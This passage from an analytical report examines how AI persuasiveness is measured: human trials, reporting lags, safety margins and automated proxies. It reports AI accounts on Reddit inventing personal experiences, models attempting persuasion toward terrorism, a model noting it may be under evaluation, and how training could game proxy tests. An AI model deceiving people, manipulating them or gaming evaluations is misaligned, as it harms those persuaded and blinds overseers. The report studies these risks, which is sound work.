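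The last column shows average accuracy, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. This is a good reply to the objection that participants were trying to please the researchers, since those who hadn't noticed the chatbot's aim could hardly have cooperated with it.

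Replacing search with a chatbot made little difference until the model had instructions to promote particular books. The 5.7-point reduction from labels was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation gives an interval for the change of about −12.5 to 1.1 points, so labels may have helped somewhat. A "Sponsored" label is less explicit than the full instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their participants, and a shopper may not mind that a book is sponsored if it looks good.

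Participants could then exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups, so people did not value the promoted books noticeably less. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

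Participants made a real choice, but little was at stake because they weren't spending their own money and many of the books were probably acceptable to the same reader. Steering someone from one acceptable book to another is much easier than selling them something they don't want. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models, but with about 80 people per model in each group, they could reliably detect only gaps of around 20 percentage points or more.

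### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid an artificial setting entirely. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's short account of the experiment, describes three versions of the AI. The first received only the post. The second also received the person's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third imitated comments that had earned deltas. In each case, the AI wrote 16 replies, another model chose the best in a knockout contest, and a researcher checked it before posting.

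The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time (13% to 25%) and the generic ones 17% (12% to 23%), so personal information again made no detectable difference. Replies from the model trained to imitate successful comments earned one only 9% of the time. Similar training produced only a tiny gain in the 19-model trial. Replies by human users earned a delta about 3% of the time.

The sixfold advantage over people is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but not to AI or human replies. Human users chose which posts to answer and presumably put less work into each reply than the software, which discarded 15 of every 16 drafts. The team also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had later been deleted, which could have distorted the results. Forum members who ask to have their minds changed are also unusually open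 to persuasion.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and condemned it. No one on the forum had agreed to take part, its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the software had profiled people without their knowledge. Some accounts had made up personal experiences, including surviving a sexual assault. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish it in full. Other researchers therefore have only a short summary of the best-known field test.

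Consent and realism conflict in field experiments on AI persuasion. Telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them can change how they respond, but hiding it means manipulating them without their permission. As a compromise, participants in the shopping experiments agreed to join a study, learned about the sponsored books afterwards and could then change their decision about the cash.

Election campaigns could also test AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A campaign could openly identify the AI, choose at random which voters it contacts, and compare turnout using public records. The trial would include everyone who ignored the messages, so the average effect would probably be small, and detecting it would take far more people than a survey experiment.

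## How long the experiments take compared with model releases

Field trials and larger samples would give firmer answers about AI persuasion, but they take longer, and companies keep releasing models in the meantime. The delay affects regulators and the public more, because they have to wait for a report, while a company can act on its own trial as soon as its staff have analysed the data.

### Dates of the main experiments

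The table's last column gives examples of newer models the same companies had released by the latest publication date in each row.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | Publication | Newest model tested | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy conversations | 19 January to 9 March 2024 | Preprint, April 2024; *Science*, September 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o |
| American voter experiment | 22 August to 2 November 2024 | *Nature*, December 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-5 |
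| 19-model trial | 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 | Preprint, July 2025; *Science*, December 2025 | GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Yale comparison, first study | August 2025 | Preprint, March 2026 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 |
| Yale comparison, second study | November 2025 | Preprint, March 2026 | Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
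| Expert persuaders | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 | Preprint, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (the study used 2.5 Pro) |

The reporting lag is the time from the end of fieldwork to the first public report. It was roughly a month for the conspiracy and expert-persuader experiments, two months for the 19-model trial, and four and seven months for the two Yale studies. The lag for the American voter experiment was 13 months. Journal publication adds more delay. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) announced the conspiracy paper's publication in *Science* on 12 September, six months after the last participant finished.

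Companies replace their leading models within a few months. According to the release dates in Chen and colleagues, OpenAI followed o3 (April 2025) with GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic followed Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) with Opus 4.5 in late November. The model tested can therefore still be current if an experiment takes a week and is published a month later, but it will almost always be old if the results appear only in a journal.

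Soon after the Yale researchers launched their first study in August 2025, companies released a new group of models, so the researchers ran a second study in November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out too late to be included. They used GPT-5.2 to rate the transcripts when they analysed how GPT-5 and the other chatbots had persuaded people, so a newer model than any they had tested was available before their paper appeared.

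In the expert-persuader study, fieldwork lasted seven months, and the models changed during that time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google released its successor about a month after the study began. They also used newer models from other companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The debaters probably faced older models, because they took part only in the first two experiments, and half of those conversations took place around November 2025 or earlier, at least ten months before the September 2026 follow-up.

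By December 2026 Google had moved on to Gemini 4. None of the experiments in the table includes it, so the public evidence on its persuasiveness comes mainly from Google's own safety report.

### Where the time goes

**Design.** None of the teams reports how long it spent planning, but Costello and colleagues fixed a mistake in the conspiracy experiment quickly. After the February round, they noticed that a question about joining a protest didn't specify whether the protest would support or oppose the conspiracy theory. They rewrote the question and began another round five days after the previous one ended. Reusing a questionnaire that has already worked saves planning time and makes the new results easier to compare with the old.

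**Ethics approval.** The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classed the conspiracy experiment as minimal risk and exempted it. The 19-model trial needed approval from Oxford, MIT and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. The papers don't report how long these reviews took. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a single Oxford approval for all three experiments in the trial. A team that expects to repeat a test could seek approval for the whole series in advance and change only the model.

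About 1,100 people began the first conspiracy survey within four days. The 19-model trial averaged about 480 participants a day over five months, and could presumably have recruited faster with more money. But its second experiment used models trained on conversations from the first, so the team couldn't run the two at once.

Using expert human persuaders made the 2026 study much slower. The researchers spent three weeks on a tournament to find the best amateurs, then gave the debaters 21 days' notice of the policies. A persuader and a participant also had to be online at the same time, so the team opened the platform for only four hours a day. A company testing whether a new model is more persuasive than an old one can avoid these delays by leaving out the human persuaders.

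A team that has preregistered its analysis can save time by writing the code before the data arrive. Language models can also speed up the analysis by counting and checking the claims in transcripts. But rushing this stage can introduce errors. Those in the conspiracy experiment's public data came partly from a mistake in merging code, and the researchers found them about two years later.

The only way to save time on a two-month follow-up is to report the immediate effect first, as the expert-persuader study did. Its follow-up survey in September 2026 found that most of AI's effect had gone. A company can't wait two months before each release. It could assume that a new model's effects fade about as fast as those of earlier models, which seems reasonable for similar topics, but it wouldn't have tested this.

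**Peer review.** The published reviews of the voter experiments, in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, make it possible to divide up the 13 months:

- The earliest dated review is from 17 April 2025, five and a half months after fieldwork ended. That period included the six-week follow-up, analysis, writing and the referees' reading.
- Revisions and further reviews took about four months, until 21 August.
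- *Nature* published the paper on 4 December, according to Nature Asia, another three and a half months later.

The researchers also added two countries during the revisions. Canada voted on 28 April, eleven days after the date on that first review, so they either organised the Canadian experiment very quickly or had already started it.

Peer review improved this paper a great deal. A regulator who had acted on the first version might have restricted the wrong thing, because that version attributed much of the chatbots' success to personalised arguments. The 19-model trial changed much less in the five months between its preprint in July 2025 and its journal publication in December. Its headline gains from training and instructions stayed the same, and the estimated maximum effect on people who initially disagreed went from 26.5 points to 26.1, so anyone who relied on the preprint would have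 missed very little.

With an approved protocol, a tested questionnaire and no human persuaders, a team could plausibly compare two models in two or three weeks, allowing about a week for fieldwork and the rest for checks and analysis. Google included a trial of 610 people in its release process for Gemini 3 Pro, so tests of this size can fit before a release. But outside researchers usually can't start until the model is public.

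### Which findings expire

A score for one model goes out of date first. GPT-4 Turbo's effect on conspiracy beliefs is weak evidence about the models people use now, and a score can become outdated even if the product's name stays the same, as with the two versions of GPT-4o. An old score is still useful if researchers can test the same model again beside a new one. Costello and colleagues noted that relying on a closed commercial model makes their work harder to replicate, and a company can also withdraw such a model. An open model is a better permanent reference because researchers can keep a copy.

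Comparisons between AI and other forms of persuasion also go out of date. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5, the Yale group found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertising. In August 2025, all four chatbots in the immigration experiment had larger estimated effects than the campaign video. The group attributes the change to better models, which is plausible, but differences between the two experiments may also have contributed.

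Advice about how to instruct a model can also become outdated. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best in the 19-model trial, but it had no overall benefit for the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested, and it made GPT-5 much less persuasive. The expert-persuader study nevertheless used this approach for every model in its attitude experiments. If it also makes GPT-5.4 less persuasive than a plain instruction would, the study understates how persuasive that model can be.

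The link between persuasion and the number of checkable claims has appeared again in later models. The 19-model trial found it in models available by May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found it again in the expert-persuader study, where it was about as strong among the human groups as among the AI groups. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The Yale analysis, however, found almost no association between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers.

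Part of this pattern probably reflects how people respond to arguments, and people change more slowly than models. For instance, participants in the expert-persuader study were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

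But one explanation of how AI persuades doesn't seem to apply generally. The quiz study with paid persuaders linked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". In the expert-persuader study, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and accounting for them did not reduce its lead. The explanation may still be right for the quiz, which was a different task.

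The most useful findings for a release decision are those that separate teams have reproduced with several generations of models. They indicate which instructions and subjects a new test should include, but they can't replace the test, because two models that both persuade through facts may still differ by several points.

### How much margin a slow test needs

The safety buffer in Google's framework, which is the gap between an alert threshold and the critical capability level above it, has to be wide enough that a model just below the threshold can't reach the critical level before the next result arrives. The same reasoning applies to any score below the critical level:

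L − S > g × t

- **L** is the critical level.
- **S** is the latest measured persuasive effect.
- **g** is the fastest plausible gain per month.
- **t** is the number of months until the next result, including both the wait for the next test and the time needed to run and analyse it.

Google has not published its threshold for manipulation, so this example uses assumed values on a 0 to 100 attitude scale:

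- L is 20 points. This figure is invented.
- S is 16 points, about what the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions achieved in the 19-model trial.
- g is 0.46 points a month. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the two versions are 7.7 months apart.

At 0.46 points a month, the 4-point margin would last nearly nine months. If the company tests every three months and needs one more month for each result, t is four months and the model could gain 1.8 points, which is within the margin. If the next result takes 13 months, as in the American voter experiment, the model could gain 6 points and pass the critical level well before anyone knows.

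This calculation assumes the score of 16 is exact. A cautious company would instead use the upper end of the score's confidence interval. The next table shows that upper end for a comparison between one model and a control group, using the residual standard deviation of 18 points from the earlier examples.

| People in each group | 95% margin of error (points) | Remaining margin (points) | Longest safe wait (months) |
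|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | 0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A small trial finishes sooner, but its uncertainty uses up most of the buffer, so the next test has to follow almost immediately. Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 200 per group might save about a week of recruitment, but in this example it would shorten the safe wait before the next test by more than four months.

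The result depends even more on the assumed rate of gain. The 19-model trial found a gain of 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a company increased its compute tenfold every 18 months, the gain from scale alone would be about 0.09 points a month, and a 4-point margin would last almost four years. The GPT-4o comparison gives a rate five times as high, but it is a single observation from one company, and the fastest plausible gain may be higher.

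### Flat results and sudden jumps

Google found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and its highest odds ratio was 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results might suggest that persuasion is hardly improving. If the rate of improvement, g, were really zero, any margin would last indefinitely.

But the inequality depends on the fastest plausible gain, which could be large even if a small trial finds no difference between two models. Suppose each odds ratio of 3.6 had the interval estimated earlier, about 2.0 to 6.5. The ratio between the two models' odds ratios would then have an interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.3, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds ratio could be more than twice its predecessor's, or less than half. In the earlier example, where 30% of the flashcard group changed their beliefs, multiplying the odds ratio by 2.3 would raise the Gemini group's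 share from 61% to about 78%. Google released the two models about three months apart, so these results can't rule out rapid improvement.

Several flat results in a row would be stronger evidence, particularly if Google tested the old and new models together and reported the interval for the difference. It could then use the upper end of that interval to set g. Larger trials would narrow the interval and might justify less frequent tests.

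Post-training can make a model more persuasive all at once. The calculation above spread GPT-4o's gain evenly over 7.7 months, but most of it may have come from one update. If so, that update would have used 3.5 of the 4 points of margin on the day OpenAI made it. Testing every three months gives little protection against such a sudden jump. The company would need a margin larger than the biggest jump it considers plausible, or a rule requiring a new test after any substantial post-training change.

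Other people can also make a model more persuasive after its release. In the 19-model trial, for example, adding a reward model made Meta's Llama models more persuasive. A company that measures S without the best instructions and tools a determined user is likely to have will overestimate the margin, however often it tests.

### Comparison with capability tests

Researchers can measure many other abilities much faster because a computer can mark the answers. Chen and colleagues note that between June 2024 and December 2025, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 54% to 93%, and the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 1% to 41%.

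They also cite METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete on their own. METR's results as of November 2025 included Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released late that month. The Yale researchers were testing persuasion that same month and had to leave the model out.

METR's measure depends on people too, since it defines the length of a task by how long human professionals take. But researchers can time the professionals once and give the same tasks to every later model. Persuasion experiments need more people, or at least new topics, for each comparison, because someone whose opinion has already changed is no longer a fair test for the next model.

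This difference affects some safety decisions more than others. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks with a set of challenges, which required no volunteers. Manipulation is harder to test because the harm is a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour, so decisions about it depend far more on human data than most measurements of progress in coding or mathematics do.

Human experiments need not delay a major release, because the fieldwork can take days and companies usually leave months between leading models. Their slowness matters more during development, when engineers can run an automated test after every training change but have no equally quick way to measure persuasion.

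Cost explains little of this gap. Under the earlier assumptions of £12 an hour and 20 minutes each, paying participants to compare two groups of 200 people would cost about £1,600. Repeating the comparison every day for a month would cost about £48,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford, but it would also take 12,000 participants. The 19-model trial, which recruited on Prolific, reached 42,357 different people. If a few companies tested at that rate, they would soon be relying on people who had taken part many times and knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

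## Faster tests that use few or no human participants

Automated tests need no new participants, so a developer can run them on every version of a model. These proxy tests measure something quicker than effects on people, such as the result of a game between two models or the number of claims a model makes. Their scores can inform a release decision only if they predict how much the model would persuade people, and the evidence for that varies greatly from test to test.

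### A word game between two models

In MakeMeSay, a test from OpenAI, one model (the attacker) tries to make another (the defender) say a secret codeword. The attacker may not use the word itself, so if the codeword were "umbrella", it might ask about packing for a wet holiday. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or gets through 15 turns without saying it. The score is the share of games the attacker wins.

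Winning the game takes some skill at steering a conversation without arousing suspicion, which a fraudster also needs. But the game doesn't involve changing a belief. Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy in the 19-model trial, but it helps little here. The score also depends on the defender, so companies that use different defenders can't compare their results.

xAI used the game to assess Grok 4.20 in April 2026, with a version of its smaller Grok 3 Mini as the defender. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. The company reasoned that a model that does poorly on such a simple benchmark is unlikely to pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

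The system card doesn't report the number of games or a confidence interval. Reliably detecting a fall from 13% to 8% would take about 590 games per model, which are easy to run when both players are software, so the difference may well be real. The inference from the game to persuasion is weaker. Failing an easy test rules out success on a harder one only if both require the same ability, and a model could be bad at extracting codewords but good at arguing for a policy.

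### Grok's results with people

Hackenburg and colleagues used Grok 4.20 as one of six AI persuaders in their contest with human experts. They report a pooled effect of about 12.9 points for the six models in the main text, and separate estimates in a chart and the supplement. Clark lists Grok 4.20 behind the two Claude models, so its own effect may have been below the average, and we can't tell from the pooled result whether it would have beaten the elite debaters.

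In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Yale, Grok 4 raised support for the immigration policy by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the campaign video, a lead of 5.3 points (interval roughly 1.7 to 8.9). It beat the video even though it was the least persuasive of the four chatbots on that issue and loses 87% of its MakeMeSay games. The Yale paper is dated 11 March 2026, nearly four weeks before xAI's card.

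The two verdicts on Grok 4.20 can both be true, because a persuasive model may still pose little risk if few people talk to it. But xAI's card describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", and the expert study comes much closer to testing that than a word game does. xAI could be right about the risk, but its MakeMeSay score is poor evidence for it. The drop from 13% to 8% also doesn't show that Grok became less persuasive. The Yale experiments included only the older model and the expert study only the newer one, so they can't show whether it did.

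In another result from the card, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of test scenarios where the operator's instructions encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model's better instruction-following. The scenarios covered misuse in general, but this result may matter more than the previous one because anyone setting up a deceptive chatbot would use such instructions to give it its purpose.

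### Tests of willingness

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, released in August 2025, measures whether a model will try to persuade. The model receives a statement to argue for and a message from a user explaining their view. The statements range from harmless ones, such as cake being better than pie, to recruitment for terrorism. The score is the share of cases in which the model tries to persuade the user, whether or not the attempt would work.

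In the original tests, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of the harmful cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

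Small changes in the set-up altered Gemini's score. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the task as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Gemini's attempt rate was about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude stayed near zero at both. A single score can therefore be misleading unless the tester reports the settings. Scores also rose and fell between successive versions of Gemini Pro without a steady trend, which is a good reason to run a cheap test on every version.

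A test like this can cover subjects that human trials can't. For example, a developer can check whether a model refuses to try to win people over to terrorism, although no ethical experiment could measure how many people it would persuade.

However, the test is a poor measure of how persuasive a model is. Leading models almost always comply with requests to persuade people on ordinary political subjects. A willingness test would have given all the chatbots in the Yale experiments nearly the same score, although some were clearly more persuasive than others.

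Kowal and colleagues suspect that Gemini 3 Pro is more effective at persuasion than its predecessor, as well as more willing to attempt it. In Google's trial, the estimated odds of reversing someone's view more than doubled between the two models, but some error bars covered almost the whole chart, so this is only weak evidence of an increase.

### Simulated participants and AI judges

Researchers can also avoid recruiting people by having a language model play the person being persuaded, or judge whether an argument would have convinced someone. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with discussions from an online forum whose users state whether a reply changed their view, and had several models judge the same replies.

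The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of judgements match no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. If judgements would match half the time by chance, these scores mean they matched in about 54% to 59% of cases.

A test that compares averages can still work when the models predict individuals poorly, because random errors cancel out over thousands of conversations, but systematic errors remain. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so simulated participants would probably overrate a persuader that sounds authoritative. All the models also became harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers instead of playing the person being persuaded, so a company could change its result by rewording the judge's instructions.

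Simulated groups can also be too uniform. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which puts language models through an experiment designed for people, cites earlier evidence that simulations don't reproduce the full variation of a real population. This would make simulated results look too precise. If simulated ratings had a standard deviation of 9 points instead of 18, the confidence interval would be half as wide with the same number of participants. Adding thousands more simulated people would narrow it further without correcting any bias.

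Some researchers check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces a known effect. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), one model played a persuader and another a sceptic, with personas that were 0%, 50% or 90% alike. Persuasion was consistently weakest at 0%, in line with the finding that people are more open to those who resemble them. But that finding is presumably in the models' training text, and they may just be reproducing it. A simulation could pass this check and still rank two new models by persuasiveness in the wrong order.

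A more elaborate approach separates the belief from the conversation. The simulated person in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) works in three steps:

1. It splits the persuader's message into individual claims.
2. It uses the rules of probability to update a network of connected beliefs.
3. It turns the updated beliefs into a written reply.

This shows which claim moved which belief, which is hard to tell when a language model only states that its opinion has changed. The researchers also had 171 people talk with an AI, 24 of them by voice, and found more persuasion in every group than in the control conversations. Samples of this size can show that a model persuades, but they are too small to check whether a simulator ranks similar models correctly. With the 18-point standard deviation used earlier, the average for their standard text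 group of 32 people would be uncertain by about six points either way.

A fairer check is to give artificial and human targets the same task, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) does with a persuasion game. In one experiment, the target is a bot that reasons perfectly from fixed preferences and partial information about several proposals. In the next, people replace the bot and get the same kind of preferences and information. They choose a proposal before and after the conversation, so the researchers can see how often persuasion changes the choice. Developers could test MakeMeSay in a similar way by replacing the defender with people. However, people acting on assigned preferences aren't defending their own beliefs.

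The best evidence for using an AI judge comes from the 19-model trial's reward model, which was trained on real changes of opinion and made models more persuasive by choosing their replies. It had evidently learned something about persuasion that a general-purpose judge may not know. But it helped least with the leading models, which matter most for release decisions, and choosing among one model's replies is a different task from ranking two models.

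### Counting techniques and claims

Automated counts of manipulative techniques describe how a model behaves toward people, but in Google's experiments those counts didn't consistently predict how many people changed their minds.

Counts of factual claims have tracked persuasive effect more closely. In the expert study, they accounted for 89% of the variation across 13 conditions, though counting only accurate claims lowered the figure to 75%.

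Those conditions ranged from untrained members of the public to the strongest AI models, which makes a high correlation easier to get. But a developer usually needs to compare two similar models. Suppose the effects in the 13 conditions had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The 11% of variation not explained by the number of claims would then mean an error of 3.5 × √0.11, or about 1.2 points, for each condition. The predicted difference between two models would be uncertain by about 3.2 points either way. A developer might therefore detect a sudden jump by counting claims, but couldn't tell whether a new model was one point more persuasive than the old one.

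The counts also came from conversations with real participants, who could be asked for their opinions directly. Counting claims would save a developer time only if the conversations were simulated, and simulated conversations may differ from real ones, as they did in Google's study.

Even a perfect prediction of attitudes would leave out the risk that a model changes what people do. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger effects on attitudes didn't come with larger effects on behaviour. A claim count could therefore rank two models correctly on attitudes and still fail to identify the one that gets more people to act.

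### Training against the measure

A measure that predicts persuasion well may stop doing so once developers train models to score differently on it. Suppose a regulator delays the release of any model that makes more than 30 claims per conversation. A company could train its model to make only its 15 strongest claims. The model would then be under the limit, but people might be almost as convinced as before. Training a model to give shorter answers could have the same result, even if the company didn't intend to cheat.

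How badly the measure would fail depends on why claims and persuasion go together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which their data can't separate:

- Each extra claim may persuade people a little more.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

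If the second explanation is right, a model that learned to find the convincing argument sooner could persuade just as well with far fewer claims.

Experiments have already found cases where persuasiveness did not track the number of claims. The reward model made the Llama models much more persuasive with few extra claims, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI while making far fewer claims.

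Training for one result can also change others unintentionally. A company that tracked only the persuasion score would miss the kind of accuracy loss that the UK AI Security Institute found in its more persuasive models.

Training against the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval is more defensible, because its designers want models to refuse to recruit terrorists. But its code is public, so a developer could train a model to refuse the requests in the eval while still complying with other harmful ones. Testing the model on topics and wording the developer hasn't seen would help reveal this.

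A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In 9% of xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 stated that it might be under evaluation. The company acknowledges that a model could detect a test without saying so.

### Making trials with people faster

Some of the delay in human trials is avoidable. A company could keep a standing panel of people who have already given consent and rated their views on many issues. This would save recruitment time, and several earlier ratings would predict a person's next answer better than a single one. The panel would need to be large, with a limit on how often each person took part, so that members did not become too familiar with persuasive chatbots.

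A fixed protocol makes results comparable from one release to the next, but it also needs an older model as an anchor. In the Yale experiments, for example, Chen and colleagues used the same two issues in August and November 2025 and included Grok 4 both times. Its average effect across the two issues fell from 15.8 to 11.8 percentage points. The model was nominally the same, but in November the chatbots argued against whatever position each participant held.

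Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.4 points in August, with Sonnet 4, to 6.9 in November, with Sonnet 4.5. Without Grok 4 as an anchor, Claude would seem to have made no progress, because its effect was 19.2 points in August and 18.7 in November. Grok 4's effect fell by about four points over the same period, although the model had not changed. The increase in Claude's lead is uncertain by about four points either way, and the new task may account for some of it, so it isn't firm evidence that Claude improved.

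Sharing an anchor also saves participants. The table shows how many people are needed to reliably detect a 5-point difference between each of four new models and an older one. It uses the earlier sample-size formula, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Design | Total participants |
|---|---|
| Four separate experiments, each with its own anchor group | 1,630 |
| One experiment with five equal groups | 1,020 |
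| One experiment with twice as many people in the anchor group | 910 |
| The same, with earlier ratings that explain 60% of the variance instead of 45% | 680 |

Doubling the anchor group helps because all four comparisons depend on it. The last row assumes that a standing panel's earlier ratings would reduce the residual standard deviation from 18 points to about 15.5, and a company would have to check this assumption. A neutral control group would add to these totals, but it is needed only to measure how persuasive each model is in absolute terms, for instance against a safety threshold.

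The protocol should try several instructions for the persuading model, because the best instruction varies between models, as GPT-5's results in the Yale experiments showed. Adaptive assignment makes this possible without a huge sample by sending more participants to the instructions that seem to work best.

For example, a company could test eight instructions on 50 people each and drop the weaker four. It would then test the remaining four on 100 more people each, drop two, and test the last two on 200 more each. This takes 1,200 people and tests each finalist on 350, while an equal split would test every instruction on 150. The first round is imprecise and might eliminate the best instruction by chance, but that is likely only if others are nearly as good. The winner's score will tend to be too high because luck helped it win, so the company should measure its effect again with new participants.

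Adaptive assignment suits persuasion experiments because participants rate their views within minutes of starting, so the software can update the assignment odds every day. It wouldn't speed up a study of how long effects last.

### Evidence needed to replace a human trial

Before a proxy could replace a human trial, its developers would need to publish predictions for models they hadn't used to build it, then compare those predictions with results from people. This is a much harder test than fitting old data. They would also need to test many models. If a proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with persuasive effects across eight models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be weak. With 30 models, it would run from about 0.6 to 0.9.

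Those models should include close competitors and successive versions of the same model, because telling a very small model from a leading one doesn't help with a release decision. The tests should also cover subjects such as finance and health, and behaviour as well as attitudes. For a safety test, the most important figure is how many of the models that exceed the limit with people go unflagged by the proxy, because the proxy could miss a dangerous model even if its average correlation is high.

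The proxy would then have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. A separate team could train a model to score as low as possible on the proxy while remaining persuasive, then test the model on people. If the team succeeded easily, developers could also produce such a model, by accident or on purpose.

Outside researchers would struggle to do this work because the UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from the expert study. Many contain personal data, and transcripts that record how much people's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues have released measures computed from the transcripts, so others can check their claim counts but cannot test a new judge that has to read the conversations. The institute could run other teams' proxies on its private data and publish only the scores.

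No evidence of this quality supports any of the automated tests described here. The tests can still be useful if companies respond to a worrying score by running a human trial, but don't cancel a trial because of a reassuring score.

### Combining automated tests with human trials

A mixed scheme could work as follows:

1. **During development**, the company runs willingness tests, claim counts and a judge trained on human data after every substantial change to the model. A marked rise in any of them triggers a human trial.
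2. **Before a major release**, it runs a human trial whatever the automated scores. With 200 people each for the new model, an older anchor and a neutral chat, and separate groups for politics, finance and health, this takes 1,800 people. At the earlier rate of about £4 per person, payments come to £7,200.
3. **After release**, larger trials measure smaller differences, behaviour and how long the effects last. The company uses the results to recalibrate its automated tests.

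Before release, the company should test the new model both with its normal safeguards and in a version that doesn't refuse, since refusals can hide how persuasive a model is. The 1,800 people are enough to test only one of these versions, and testing the other would take another 600.

The company should also run human trials on some randomly chosen minor updates, even when every automated score looks safe. If it tested only the updates that its proxies flagged, it would discover the proxies' false alarms but not the persuasive models they missed.
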